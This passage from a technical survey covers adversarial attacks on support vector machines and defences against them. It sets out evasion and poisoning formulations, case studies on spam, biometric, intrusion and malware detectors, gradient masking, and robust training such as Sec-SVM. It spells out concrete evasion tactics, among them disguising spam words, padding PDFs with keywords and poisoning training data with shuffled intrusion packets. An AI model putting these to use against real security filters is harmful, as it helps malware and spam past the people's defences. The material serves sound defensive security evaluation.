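Some of these items make others redundant. An attacker who knows the first three can obtain the fourth by training the SVM himself, and one who knows the features and the weights doesn't need feedback. An attacker with limited knowledge may have to train a surrogate on substitute data. The chapter advises designers to assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the algorithm, because a system whose security depends on a secret can fail badly when the secret is discovered.

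The attacker's capability has four parts: whether he can alter training data, test data or both; whether he can change the proportions of the two classes; how many and which inputs of each class he controls; and which features he can change, and by how much. The last part depends heavily on the application. For example, adding objects to a PDF file is easy, but removing them without corrupting the file is hard, so an attacker can raise a keyword count but not lower it.

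With these three things settled, finding the attack becomes an optimisation problem. For evasion, starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between the original and altered inputs. To poison an SVM with one inserted point x_c, he solves

maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ g_c(xₖ)) subject to x_lb ≤ x_c ≤ x_ub

where g_c is the discriminant function of an SVM trained on the clean data plus x_c, and x_lb and x_ub are the lowest and highest feature values he can use. The sum runs over separate validation data, because the attacker wants the SVM to fail on new inputs and not only on those it trained on. Poisoning is the harder problem of the two, since the SVM itself changes with every candidate point.

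### Building the manipulated data sets

The designer now needs training and test sets that look as they would under attack. Biggio and colleagues describe such data with a hidden variable A for each input, which is true if the attacker has manipulated the input and false otherwise. The inputs in class y are then a mixture:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, A = true) p(A = true | y) + p(x | y, A = false) p(A = false | y)

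The untouched inputs follow the same distribution as the original data. The distribution of the manipulated inputs usually has no known formula, so the designer generates a set of simulated attack inputs and samples from it.

The designer first splits the original data into training and test parts in the usual way, for example by cross-validation. To fill a set with n examples, he repeats three steps n times:

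1. Draw a class, legitimate or malicious, in the proportions expected under attack.
2. Draw whether the attacker has manipulated this example.
3. Draw the example itself from the matching stock, with replacement.

If half of a 1,000-email test set is spam and the spammer disguises 40% of his messages, the set will contain, on average, 500 legitimate emails, 300 ordinary spam messages and 200 disguised ones. The designer then trains and tests the classifier on these sets as usual, averages the results over the splits, and repeats the process for the next budget.

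This works as long as the attack inputs don't depend on one another, but inserted training points often do. Training on one poisoned point moves the SVM's boundary, which may also move the most damaging place for the next point. If the designer computed every point against the clean SVM, a search that always began from the same place would return the same point each time. For attacks like this, the designer first draws all the classes and the untouched examples, then adds the attack points one at a time, computing each against a training set that already contains the earlier ones.

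Adding points one at a time makes the calculation manageable, but it doesn't guarantee finding the most damaging set, because the attacker picks each point without considering how it will combine with later ones. The chapter leaves optimising several points together to future work.

### Three case studies

Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on three security systems, with a different kind of attacker in each.

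| | Spam filter | Identity check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | linear SVM or logistic regression | likelihood ratio of two matching scores | one-class SVM with an RBF kernel |
| Goal | get any spam through | pass as one particular person | get any intrusion through |
| Knowledge | features and weights | the victim's identity and the traits in use | features and type of classifier |
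| Capability | alter words in every test spam message | fake one trait | insert packets into the training data |
| Budget | words changed per message | one perfect fake | share of the training set |

The spam experiment used the first 20,000 emails, in order of arrival, from the public TREC 2007 collection. The first half was for training and the second for testing. The designer has to choose between two methods of learning a linear classifier, a linear SVM and logistic regression, and among sets of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which makes eight possible models.

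The spammer may insert words typical of legitimate email or obscure words typical of spam, up to a fixed number of changes. Each change alters the score by the word's absolute weight, so his best attack is to go through the words from largest absolute weight to smallest and make every change that lowers the score until he reaches the limit. With the four-word filter from the previous section, the message "cheap pills" scores 2.3. Obscuring "cheap" lowers the score to 0.3, inserting "meeting" lowers it to −1.2, and obscuring "pills" and inserting "regards" lower it to −3.2. A human reader can still understand "che4p", so the message still advertises the pills.

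Biggio and colleagues measured performance without fixing a threshold, using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate email wrongly blocked at each possible threshold. They took the area under the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate email, so a perfect filter scores 0.1.

Without an attack, the eight models performed so similarly that a designer could have picked any of them. The security evaluation curve showed that as the number of changed words grew, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven, including all four SVMs. Every model's score fell to zero between 30 and 50 changes, meaning all the spam got through.

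The identity check combines a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. It isn't an SVM, but the framework applies to any classifier. Many engineers believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits to fool such a system. The data from 517 people consisted of 517 genuine pairs of matching scores and 266,772 impostor pairs. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the pairs for training. To simulate a perfect fake, they replaced one of the impostor's two scores with a genuine user's score.

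When the system is set to accept 90% of genuine users, the ordinary test predicts that it will accept one impostor in 1,000. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face has a 10% chance of getting in, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint has about a 70% chance. Real fakes are rarely perfect, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. A simulation can overstate the danger if it gives the attacker abilities he doesn't have.

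The third system inspects packets sent to a web server. A one-class SVM learns from normal traffic alone and flags whatever looks different. Each packet has 256 features, which record how often each byte value occurs in it. The training set held 20,000 normal packets from one day, and the test set held 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. The designer has to choose between 0.5 and 0.01 for the RBF kernel's γ.

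The attacker inserts packets into the training data with the same byte frequencies as his planned intrusions. He can make such a packet by shuffling the bytes of a real intrusion, which leaves the features unchanged but makes the packet harmless, so nobody has a reason to discard it. Biggio and colleagues increased the share of inserted packets from zero to half of the training set.

On clean data, the SVM performed slightly better with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. It was already worse with γ = 0.5 when inserted packets made up about 1% of the training data, which is some 200 packets, roughly the number of intrusions in the test set. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the inserted share passed 30%, and then fell only slightly. A large γ makes the SVM form a narrow peak of acceptance around each training packet, including the inserted ones, and the later intrusions fall within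 those peaks. The score varies more smoothly when γ is small, and stays low where the inserted packets lie.

Here the two curves cross, so the better choice of γ depends on how much training data the attacker can insert. If it is less than 1%, the designer loses a little accuracy by choosing γ = 0.01, but if it is 1% or more, that choice avoids a sharp fall in performance. The procedure doesn't determine which amount is realistic, so the designer has to estimate it from what he knows about the network.

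### Is the measured damage the worst case?

In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues state that assuming the attacker has perfect knowledge gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. They make a similar claim for poisoning, where assuming the attacker knows the training data is supposed to reveal the maximum error an attacker can cause. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), on which the chapter's treatment of poisoning builds, also calls its approach a worst-case analysis.

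These claims, like the similar one by Biggio and Roli, hold only if the attack is optimal. If an SVM's accuracy falls to 70% under the attack the designer found, 70% is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, not a lower bound. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge may fail to find the best attack because the search is hard.

The chapter contains evidence that this happens. For evasion it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers the SVM's score fastest. With an RBF kernel, the score is nearly flat far from the training points, so the descent can stall there before the SVM classifies the input as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the malicious input towards known legitimate ones. Against one RBF SVM that detects malicious PDFs, this attack succeeded significantly more often than plain descent with the same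 knowledge and number of permitted changes, so plain descent can't have been the worst case.

The poisoning search has the same problem, and Biggio and colleagues concede that their method isn't optimal. A single inserted image raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20% in the best of five searches from different starting points. When they added several points and searched only once for each, the added points had to make up 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error.

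The spam experiment is an exception, because its classifiers are linear and the attack is exact. The attack lowers every spam message's score as far as the budget allows, so it is the worst case at every threshold. The experiment therefore ranks the eight models by their worst-case performance on those test emails at that budget.

The intrusion detector experiment gives much stronger evidence that γ = 0.5 is vulnerable than that γ = 0.01 is secure. Biggio and colleagues chose the inserted packets by intuition, expecting copies of future intrusions to do the most harm, rather than by solving an optimisation problem. The steep fall for γ = 0.5 shows damage that an attacker could cause, but the nearly flat curve for γ = 0.01 shows only that this attack fails. Choosing γ = 0.01 is still sensible, though packets designed against the smoother classifier might do more harm.

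A designer can make such a curve more trustworthy by starting the search from several points, trying different attacks, and keeping the worst result at each budget. The designer can also check whether measured performance ever improves as the attacker's budget grows. True worst-case performance never does, because an attacker with a larger budget can always carry out the attack he would have chosen with a smaller one. If measured performance improves by more than sampling noise would explain, the search has missed a better attack. These checks don't turn the curve into a guarantee, and the designer still needs a certificate to put an upper bound on the damage.

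Even an exact worst case applies only to the data and the attacker in the simulation. Biggio and colleagues list two basic limitations of their framework. Its results depend on the data, and it gives only general guidance on simulating attacks. The alternative is a full mathematical model of the problem and the attacker, which is very difficult to build for a real system.

The result depends heavily on the search, so it helps if other people can repeat the search and try to improve it. In 2013 Corona, Biggio and Maiorca released AdversariaLib, an open-source library that automates the evaluation of classifiers under attack. Biggio and colleagues also published the code and data for the chapter's experiments, so anyone with a stronger attack can run it against the same SVMs with the same budget and measure how much it lowers the curve.

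## Evading linear and kernel SVMs at test time

To evade a trained SVM, the attacker looks for the input with the lowest score g(x) within a distance d_max of the original. For a linear SVM, this input can be calculated directly from the weights, but a kernel SVM has no such formula. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017; first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to search for it, adapting a technique Golland published for kernel classifiers in 2002. Their attack works on any classifier whose score has a derivative, so they also tried it on neural networks.

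### Following the score downhill

An attacker who aims for the lowest score, instead of stopping just past the boundary, has some margin if the threshold is slightly stricter than expected. He also doesn't need to know the threshold, which designers often move away from zero to keep false alarms at a fixed rate. If the search finds the lowest score possible within the budget, the designer can also tell whether evasion is possible by checking whether that score is below the threshold.

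The attack repeats a few simple steps:

1. Start at the original malicious input x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient ∇g(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. Scale it to length 1 and move a small step in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point breaks a constraint, project it back to the edge of the permitted region. When the budget limits the straight-line distance, this means shrinking the total change to length d_max, which gives x⁰ + d_max (x − x⁰)/‖x − x⁰‖.
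4. Stop when another step no longer lowers the score appreciably.

The score of an SVM is a weighted sum of kernel values, so its gradient is Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ), and the attacker only has to differentiate the kernel:

| Kernel | ∇k(x, xᵢ) | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ | equals w everywhere |
| Polynomial | p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ | changes direction and size with x |
| RBF | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ) | fades to zero far from the training points |

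During gradient descent with the RBF kernel, every malicious training point with a non-zero coefficient pushes the attack point away, and every such legitimate point pulls it closer. The exponential in the kernel makes the effect of distant points very weak, so the nearest training points usually determine the direction in which the attack point moves.

Many security features are counts, such as the number of times a word appears in an email, so an attacker can change them only by whole units. Biggio and colleagues pick the permitted change that best matches the direction in which the score falls fastest, which usually means changing the feature with the largest gradient component. This avoids computing the score after every permitted single change, which requires many evaluations when there are many features. They skip any change that would raise the score. This can happen because the gradient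 describes very small steps, and a whole-unit change may go past a minimum to a point where the score is higher.

### A case where descent fails

Suppose an RBF SVM has one feature and trains on two examples, a malicious one at x = 1 and a legitimate one at x = −1. With γ = ½ and C = 1, both coefficients reach the ceiling C. If the offset b is zero, the score is

g(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) − exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

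The score is positive for every x above 0 and negative for every x below 0, so the boundary is at 0. The score peaks near x = 1.2.

An attacker who starts at x = 0.5 has a score of 0.56. Moving left lowers the score because it takes the attacker away from the malicious example and toward the legitimate one. The attacker crosses the boundary at x = 0 and can continue to about x = −1.2, where the score is lowest.

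An attacker who starts at x = 3 has a score of only 0.135, but descent moves him farther right. The malicious example pushes him that way with a force of 0.27, while the legitimate one, four units away, pulls him back with a force of 0.0013. His score falls to 0.011 at x = 4 and 0.0003 at x = 5, approaching zero without ever turning negative. With a budget of 4 he could have reached x = −1, where the score is −0.86. A larger budget doesn't help, since descent would only move him farther right.

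Whether an attacker can evade an RBF SVM by moving away from the training data depends on the offset b. Far from all the training data, the kernel terms vanish and the score tends to b, so the sign of b determines whether the SVM accepts or flags inputs there. In this example, the training problem has many equally good solutions, with b anywhere between −0.135 and 0.135. If training returns b = −0.05, an attacker who starts at x = 3 and moves away from the data evades the SVM at about x = 3.45. The same descent can therefore succeed against one SVM and fail against another that fits the training data equally well.

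### Pulling the attack towards legitimate samples

Biggio and colleagues dealt with the flat regions by adding a second term to the attacker's objective. He now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n legitimate samples that he has collected. The sum is a kernel density estimate, which is large where legitimate samples are common and small where there are none. The constant h determines how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ determines how much the term counts. They call it the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

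If the attacker in the one-dimensional example has one legitimate sample, at x = −1, and λ = 6 and h = 4, the mimicry term pulls him left at x = 3 with a force of 0.55. This is more than the 0.27 pushing him right, so he now moves left to x = −1 and evades the SVM.

On this route, the attacker's score rises from 0.135 to 0.89 before it falls. If his budget runs out at x = 2, his score is 0.60 and he looks more suspicious than when he started. The mimicry term can also steer him away from a closer evading point. When b = −0.05, he could evade detection by moving 0.45 to the right, but the term sends him almost three units to the left. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues warn that the attack may miss evading points in regions without data, and that this matters most when the budget is small.

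Mimicry also helps when the attacker doesn't know the target's weights and has to work on a surrogate. The surrogate's score is least reliable in regions where neither classifier had training data, so an input there that evades the surrogate may not evade the target. An input that resembles known legitimate samples is more likely to evade the target.

### Turning a three into a seven

The first demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images to distinguish threes from sevens, then attacked a three that it classified correctly. The attacker knew the classifier exactly and could change the image's grey levels by a total of 5,000, using 10 of this total at each step. The full 5,000 is 2.5% of the difference between an all-black image and an all-white one.

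Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly. After 500 steps the SVM firmly classified the image as a seven, although it only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image was a recognisable mixture of a three and a seven.

A linear SVM's score keeps falling as the image moves in the direction −w, even when the image no longer resembles a real digit. An attacker can therefore evade the classifier by making the image less like a three, and making it look like a seven does not help. The demonstration used a single image, so it shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

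### Hiding malware in PDF files

The second experiment measured how often the attack works on a realistic task. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) describes PDF files as the most dangerous carriers of malware from 2010 to 2014. A PDF file consists of objects labelled with keywords such as /JavaScript, which marks a script, and /OpenAction, which marks an action the PDF reader should perform when it opens the file. Anyone can update a file by appending new objects and a new index without changing the old contents, so adding keywords is much easier than removing them.

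The detector counted how often each keyword occurred in a file. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split these at random into training and test sets of 500 files each and averaged the results over five such splits. Each training set contained about 100 different keywords, and the researchers capped each count at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any. For each limit on added keywords, the researchers measured the share of malicious files that the detector missed when it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones. Each test set had roughly 250 legitimate files, so 0.5% is about one file and the threshold depended on very few examples.

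With perfect knowledge and no mimicry, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so he kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. He had to switch to another keyword only when the first reached its cap of 100, which seldom happened because he could add at most 50.

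The share of missed malware rose more gradually with the RBF SVM than with the linear SVM as the attacker's budget grew, for several values of γ. Changing C from 1 to 0.1 or 100 made no significant difference.

Biggio and colleagues then tested an attacker who did not know the trained classifier. The attacker knew the features and that the target was an SVM, and had 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. He submitted these files to the target, recorded the labels it returned and trained a surrogate classifier on the labeled files. Attacks computed on the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. The 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, which made the attacker's task easier than it might be in practice.

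The mimicry term had opposite effects on the two kernels. Its gradient is on the order of 1/(nh), so its weight λ has to be large for the term to have any influence. Biggio and colleagues set λ = 500 when using the 50 nearest legitimate files and h = 10.

| Target | Attacker's knowledge | Effect of adding mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | perfect or limited | fewer evasions |
| RBF SVM (C = 1, γ = 1) | perfect | significantly more evasions |
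| RBF SVM | limited | no significant improvement |

Against the linear SVM, mimicry only diverted the attacker from the best route, so the same result took more keywords. Against the RBF SVM with perfect knowledge, it moved the attack out of regions where plain descent had stalled. The additions-only rule also limited mimicry, because an attacker who can't remove keywords can't imitate a legitimate file that has fewer of them. The last row comes from the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues.

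### Was the RBF SVM really harder to evade?

The linear SVM's curve shows the true worst case because the attack is exact, as in the earlier spam experiment. The RBF SVM's curve understates the worst case, because it includes only the evasions that plain gradient descent found, and mimicry found more.

The neural networks in the same experiment appeared even more robust than the SVMs. Biggio and colleagues explained that the networks' score is so flat far from the boundary that plain gradient descent couldn't make progress for many malicious files. Adding mimicry made the attack much more successful.

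Researchers later named this problem gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as a defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attack, for example because it is tiny or points the wrong way. The defender may do this unintentionally. Both problems affect the attacker who starts at x = 3 in the one-dimensional example, though nobody designed the RBF kernel as a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that masking can make attacks fail without reducing the number of inputs that would evade the classifier.

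Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how the success of plain descent depends on γ. They trained two-class RBF SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and gave the attack 30 steps, since longer attacks would leave changes that a person could easily spot. These are the results for ones and twos:

| γ | Accuracy without attack | Ones turned into twos | Twos turned into ones |
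|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The SVM's ordinary accuracy hardly changes, while the attack on ones goes from always succeeding to almost always failing. Most of the drop in the attack's success rate occurs between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.125. The SVM in the last row also had a much smaller C, but Han and Rubinstein found that C had much less effect than γ. The same attack succeeded every time against linear SVMs.

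Han and Rubinstein's explanation matches the one-dimensional example. A larger γ makes each training point's influence fade faster. If the distance between the support vectors of the two classes is large compared with the width of the kernel, the score is nearly flat in the gap between them, and the descent gets stuck there. Han and Rubinstein could predict the attack's success without running it, using the share of support vectors that had one of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ. For ones turned into twos, this share was 100% at γ = 0.05, 68.4% at γ = 0.1 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

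Han and Rubinstein suggest choosing γ carefully as a simple way to thwart gradient descent. This is poor protection against an attacker who can change methods, and they also supplied a better attack for SVMs with more than two classes. Such an SVM computes a separate score for each class and picks the highest. Plain gradient descent lowers the top score, but near a gap it also lowers the runner-up's score, so the runner-up may never overtake it. Their attack instead lowers the ratio of the top score to the runner-up's.

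With all ten MNIST digits and γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded on about 24% of the images and the ratio attack on 100%. With each pixel scaled from 0 to 1, the ratio attack changed an image's pixels by an average total of about 17.7 across five RBF SVMs and about 20.3 across five linear SVMs, so the RBF SVMs were, if anything, slightly easier to evade. Smaller changes might also have worked, but these averages give little support to the RBF SVMs' apparent advantage in this task. On US Postal Service digits, the ratio attack raised the success rate from 38.2% to 71.2%. The runner-up's score was always negative there, and in that case lowering the ratio doesn't necessarily bring the two scores closer together.

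The ratio attack doesn't work on a two-class SVM, because the two scores are the same number with opposite signs and their ratio is always −1. But a similar attack works in the one-dimensional example, where the score is a malicious term minus a legitimate term and is negative exactly when the legitimate term is larger. The ratio of the malicious term to the legitimate one simplifies to e²ˣ, whose logarithm is 2x. The slope of 2x is the same everywhere, so an attacker who lowers this logarithm moves steadily left from any starting point, including x = 3. The flat region was a property of the attacker's original objective. The slope won't be this uniform for an SVM with hundreds of support vectors, but its designer still can't assume that an attacker will keep using the objective that fails.

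Raising γ may also make other attacks easier. In the previous section, inserting a small share of packets into the training data defeated the intrusion detector only at the larger of the two γ values.

### Solving for the boundary directly

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, avoided the downhill path altogether. They looked for the smallest change r that takes the score of a malicious input just past the boundary, to −ε. At the best such r, two conditions must hold for some positive number μ:

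2r + μ∇g(x + r) = 0

g(x + r) = −ε

The first condition is that the change points in the direction of steepest descent of the score at the point where the change ends, and the second is that this point lies just across the boundary. Together they give as many equations as unknowns, and Su and Li used a standard numerical solver on them. In the one-dimensional example, with x = 3, the only solution is r ≈ −3, the evasion that descent missed.

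They used ε = 10⁻⁵ and reported a 100% success rate against SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels on 366 handwritten zeros and ones, and against an RBF SVM on 4,038 small photographs of dogs and trucks. They also proved that some evading input always exists, because the attacker can replace his input entirely with a legitimate training example that the SVM classifies correctly.

That proof shows why a success rate of 100% means little by itself. Su and Li set no limit on the size of the change, so their figure is not a point on a security evaluation curve. They judged the changes by eye and report that the altered photographs looked basically the same as the originals. The equations may also have several solutions, and the solver can return one that isn't the smallest change. Finally, a score of −10⁻⁵ barely crosses the boundary, so a slightly stricter threshold would catch it.

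Some of the RBF kernel's advantage may still be real. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated the smallest change needed to alter an SVM's classification of MNIST digits, and found that one RBF SVM combined good accuracy with high robustness. This is plausible because curved boundaries can lie farther from the data than flat ones. But Su and Li describe these estimates as approximate. If the search missed a smaller change, the measured robustness is too high, as it was in the PDF experiment.

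### Diagnosing a failed attack

A designer who sees an attack fail needs to know whether the classifier resisted it or the search went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six warning signs that a program can check automatically:

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Replace the part that causes this with a smooth approximation |
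| Tiny changes to the input make the attacker's objective jump about | Average it over many nearby inputs |
| The attack found an evading input but returned a later one that fails | Keep the best input found |
| The objective was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools the surrogate but not the target | Include every part of the target in the attack |
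| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the objective |

The last sign is the most useful for an RBF SVM. With no limit on the changes, an evading input certainly exists, so an attack that fails does so because the search missed it. The attacker who starts at x = 3 fails this test, and adding the mimicry term is one way to apply the remedy.

The check is harder to interpret in the PDF task because the attacker can't remove keywords, even with an unlimited budget, and so may be unable to turn his file into a copy of a legitimate one. If the attack fails under that rule, it may be because no evasion exists, so the designer would have to allow removals as well to test the search itself.

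Pintor and colleagues applied their checks to a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, which four of them had helped to design. It trains RBF SVMs on the internal signals of a neural network that classifies images, and rejects images that look abnormal. In the original evaluation, the defence handled 75% of the attacked images correctly. The checks showed that the attack used in that evaluation had stopped too early and sometimes got trapped among the rejected images. They then gave the attack more steps and an objective that avoids rejection, while keeping the same limit on changes to the image, and the defence handled only 3% correctly.

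Another attack, a widely used automatic one, reduced accuracy only to 20%. Pintor and colleagues traced this to the RBF kernel, which gives low and nearly equal scores to inputs unlike the training data. The attack divides by a difference between scores, and that difference had become extremely small. A version of the attack with a different objective reduced accuracy to 2%. Carlini and colleagues had warned about this kind of result. Researchers tune existing attacks on existing defences, so running them with their standard settings is weak evidence of a new classifier's security, and an evaluator has to design attacks for the particular system.

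Linear SVMs don't have this problem because their gradient is constant. Pintor and colleagues also attacked a linear SVM that detects Android malware, where the attacker could only add objects to an app, and none of the six signs appeared. Accuracy fell to 58% with 5 added objects and to zero with 25.

Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a classifier is secure. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which catch known faults but can't show that a program has none. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) and *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) instead describe ways to certify an SVM by trying to prove that its prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original.

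## Training SVMs to resist evasion, and proving that they do

SVM training already gives some protection against altered inputs. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, so a change to an input has little effect on a linear score. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) worked out exactly which alterations this penalty guards against in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*.

### What the ordinary penalty guards against

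Suppose an attacker may move the training inputs, as long as the lengths of all his moves add up to at most c. The designer wants the linear classifier with the lowest total hinge loss after the most harmful moves. Xu and colleagues proved that if no flat boundary separates the training data, this is the same as minimising

c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

on the unaltered data, where ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the moves.

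The proof shows that the most the attacker can add to the total loss is c‖w‖_q. Moving xᵢ by δᵢ changes its score by at most ‖w‖_q‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss never changes faster than the score, so all the moves together add at most c‖w‖_q. The attacker can reach this limit because every candidate boundary misclassifies at least one training input. That input's hinge loss is already positive, so it rises by one for each unit by which the score gets worse. The attacker uses the whole budget to move this input in the worst direction. Since this works for any w and b, the same classifier solves both problems.

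If the data are separable, the penalty can overstate the damage. In the filter that counts suspicious words, the rule g(x) = 2x − 6 gives every training email a score with an absolute value of at least 2. Shifting one email by half a word adds nothing to the loss, but the penalty for c = 0.5 is 1.

The standard SVM penalises the square of the norm, which gives the same classifier for a suitable c. Comparing the conditions for the two minima gives c = ‖w‖/C, where w is the trained weight vector. An SVM trained on 1,000 emails with C = 1 and ‖w‖ = 5 is therefore the best response to moves that total 5, or 0.005 per email on average.

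A spammer has far more freedom than this because he can alter every message he sends. If half of the 1,000 emails are spam and he can move each by a distance of 1, his moves can total 500. Xu and colleagues consider it overly conservative to train against separate worst-case moves for every input, because random noise is unlikely to push all the inputs in the most harmful direction at once. Their argument is good for noise but doesn't apply to a spammer, who pushes every message in the harmful direction on purpose.

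To train against him, the designer has to put the budget inside the hinge loss. If he can move each malicious input by up to e, its worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − g(x) + e‖w‖_q)

Globerson and Roweis's FDROP did the same for deleted features. In the word-counting filter, with C = 10 and a spammer who can disguise one word per message, FDROP moves the boundary from 3 suspicious words to 2.5. The filter then still catches the spam message with four suspicious words after the spammer disguises one. But if he can disguise two, that message looks the same as the legitimate email with two suspicious words, and no training method can classify both correctly.

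This kind of training is a min-max problem in which the designer minimises the loss that the attacker maximises. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues developed SVMs against two models of the attacker. One of these, the free-range attack, permits arbitrary corruption of the data. The choice of model matters a great deal, as the example of the two-word spammer shows. Assuming too strong an attacker reduces accuracy on ordinary data, and assuming too weak an attacker gives little protection.

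An ordinary SVM may also guard against the wrong kind of change, since its penalty suits only a 2-norm budget. If an attacker changes a few features by a lot, the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖_∞. If the attacker changes every feature slightly, it is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the norm by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and comparing the two. This could work well for natural variation, but it can't predict the changes a future attacker will make.

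### Spreading the weight over more features

Spammers and malware authors often try to change as few features as possible, so the designer should limit the largest weights. Researchers tried this before they had a theory for it. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, used heuristics to make the weights more even. Another approach is to train many linear SVMs on random parts of the data and average their weights. Globerson and Roweis objected that spreading the weight is a generic strategy that can't tailor the protection to the task.

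*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) derives the case for even weights from a limit on the classifier's sensitivity. If features range from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes K of them can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The average fall per changed feature is therefore at most the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖_∞. If the absolute weights sum to 1, this limit is lowest when all d of them equal 1/d and highest when a single feature has all the weight.

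Their classifier, Sec-SVM, solves the usual training problem with a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) subject to w_k^lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_k^ub for every feature k

The hinge loss penalises any training input that doesn't score at least 1 on the correct side, so an SVM with small weights has to use many features to reach that score. Without this penalty, the scores could shrink along with the weights, and the limits on the weights would achieve nothing. The optimisation problem remains convex. Training takes small steps down the slope of the objective, and after each step moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest permitted value.

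Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on Drebin, an Android malware detector designed to run on the phone. Drebin records the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains, and passes these to a linear SVM as binary features. The data consisted of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, trained on 30,000 apps and averaged the results over ten random splits.

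They chose the limits on the weights by cross-validation, but instead of maximising accuracy alone, they maximised

accuracy + 0.01 × (average accuracy under simulated attacks of increasing size)

The factor of 0.01 gives clean accuracy priority. A designer who expects frequent attacks could raise it and accept more errors on unaltered apps.

The attacker in the main experiment knew the weights and changed the features with the largest absolute weights first, as the spammer did in the earlier case study. He couldn't remove entries from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after he changed two features, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after he changed fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, though fifteen is 7.5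 times two. The largest weight averaged 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, about 1 for a classifier that averages 50 SVMs, and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

This attack is also exact, so the detection rates are worst-case figures for the test apps and this set of permitted changes. But the rates apply to lists of features, and an attacker would still have to build a working app that matches one.

On unaltered apps, the averaged SVMs did best, detecting more than 96% of malware at the same threshold, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were only slightly worse. A Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features, which the attacker can't remove, was significantly less accurate.

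Sec-SVM also forced the attacker to mostly remove features that are common in malware, whereas against the ordinary SVM he mostly added features that are rare in it. His most frequent change against Sec-SVM was removing a call that identifies the phone's network operator, which occurred in 46% of the malicious apps. The features he added against the ordinary SVM included a call that reads the text of an SMS message, which occurred in 2.4% of the malicious apps. Removing a function that the malware uses is likely to be harder than adding one that it doesn't use.

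An attacker who makes enough changes to his malware can give it almost the same features as benign apps. No classifier can then separate the two, however it distributes its weights. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the choice of features and conclude that designers need features that are harder to manipulate.

### Sparse weights or secure weights

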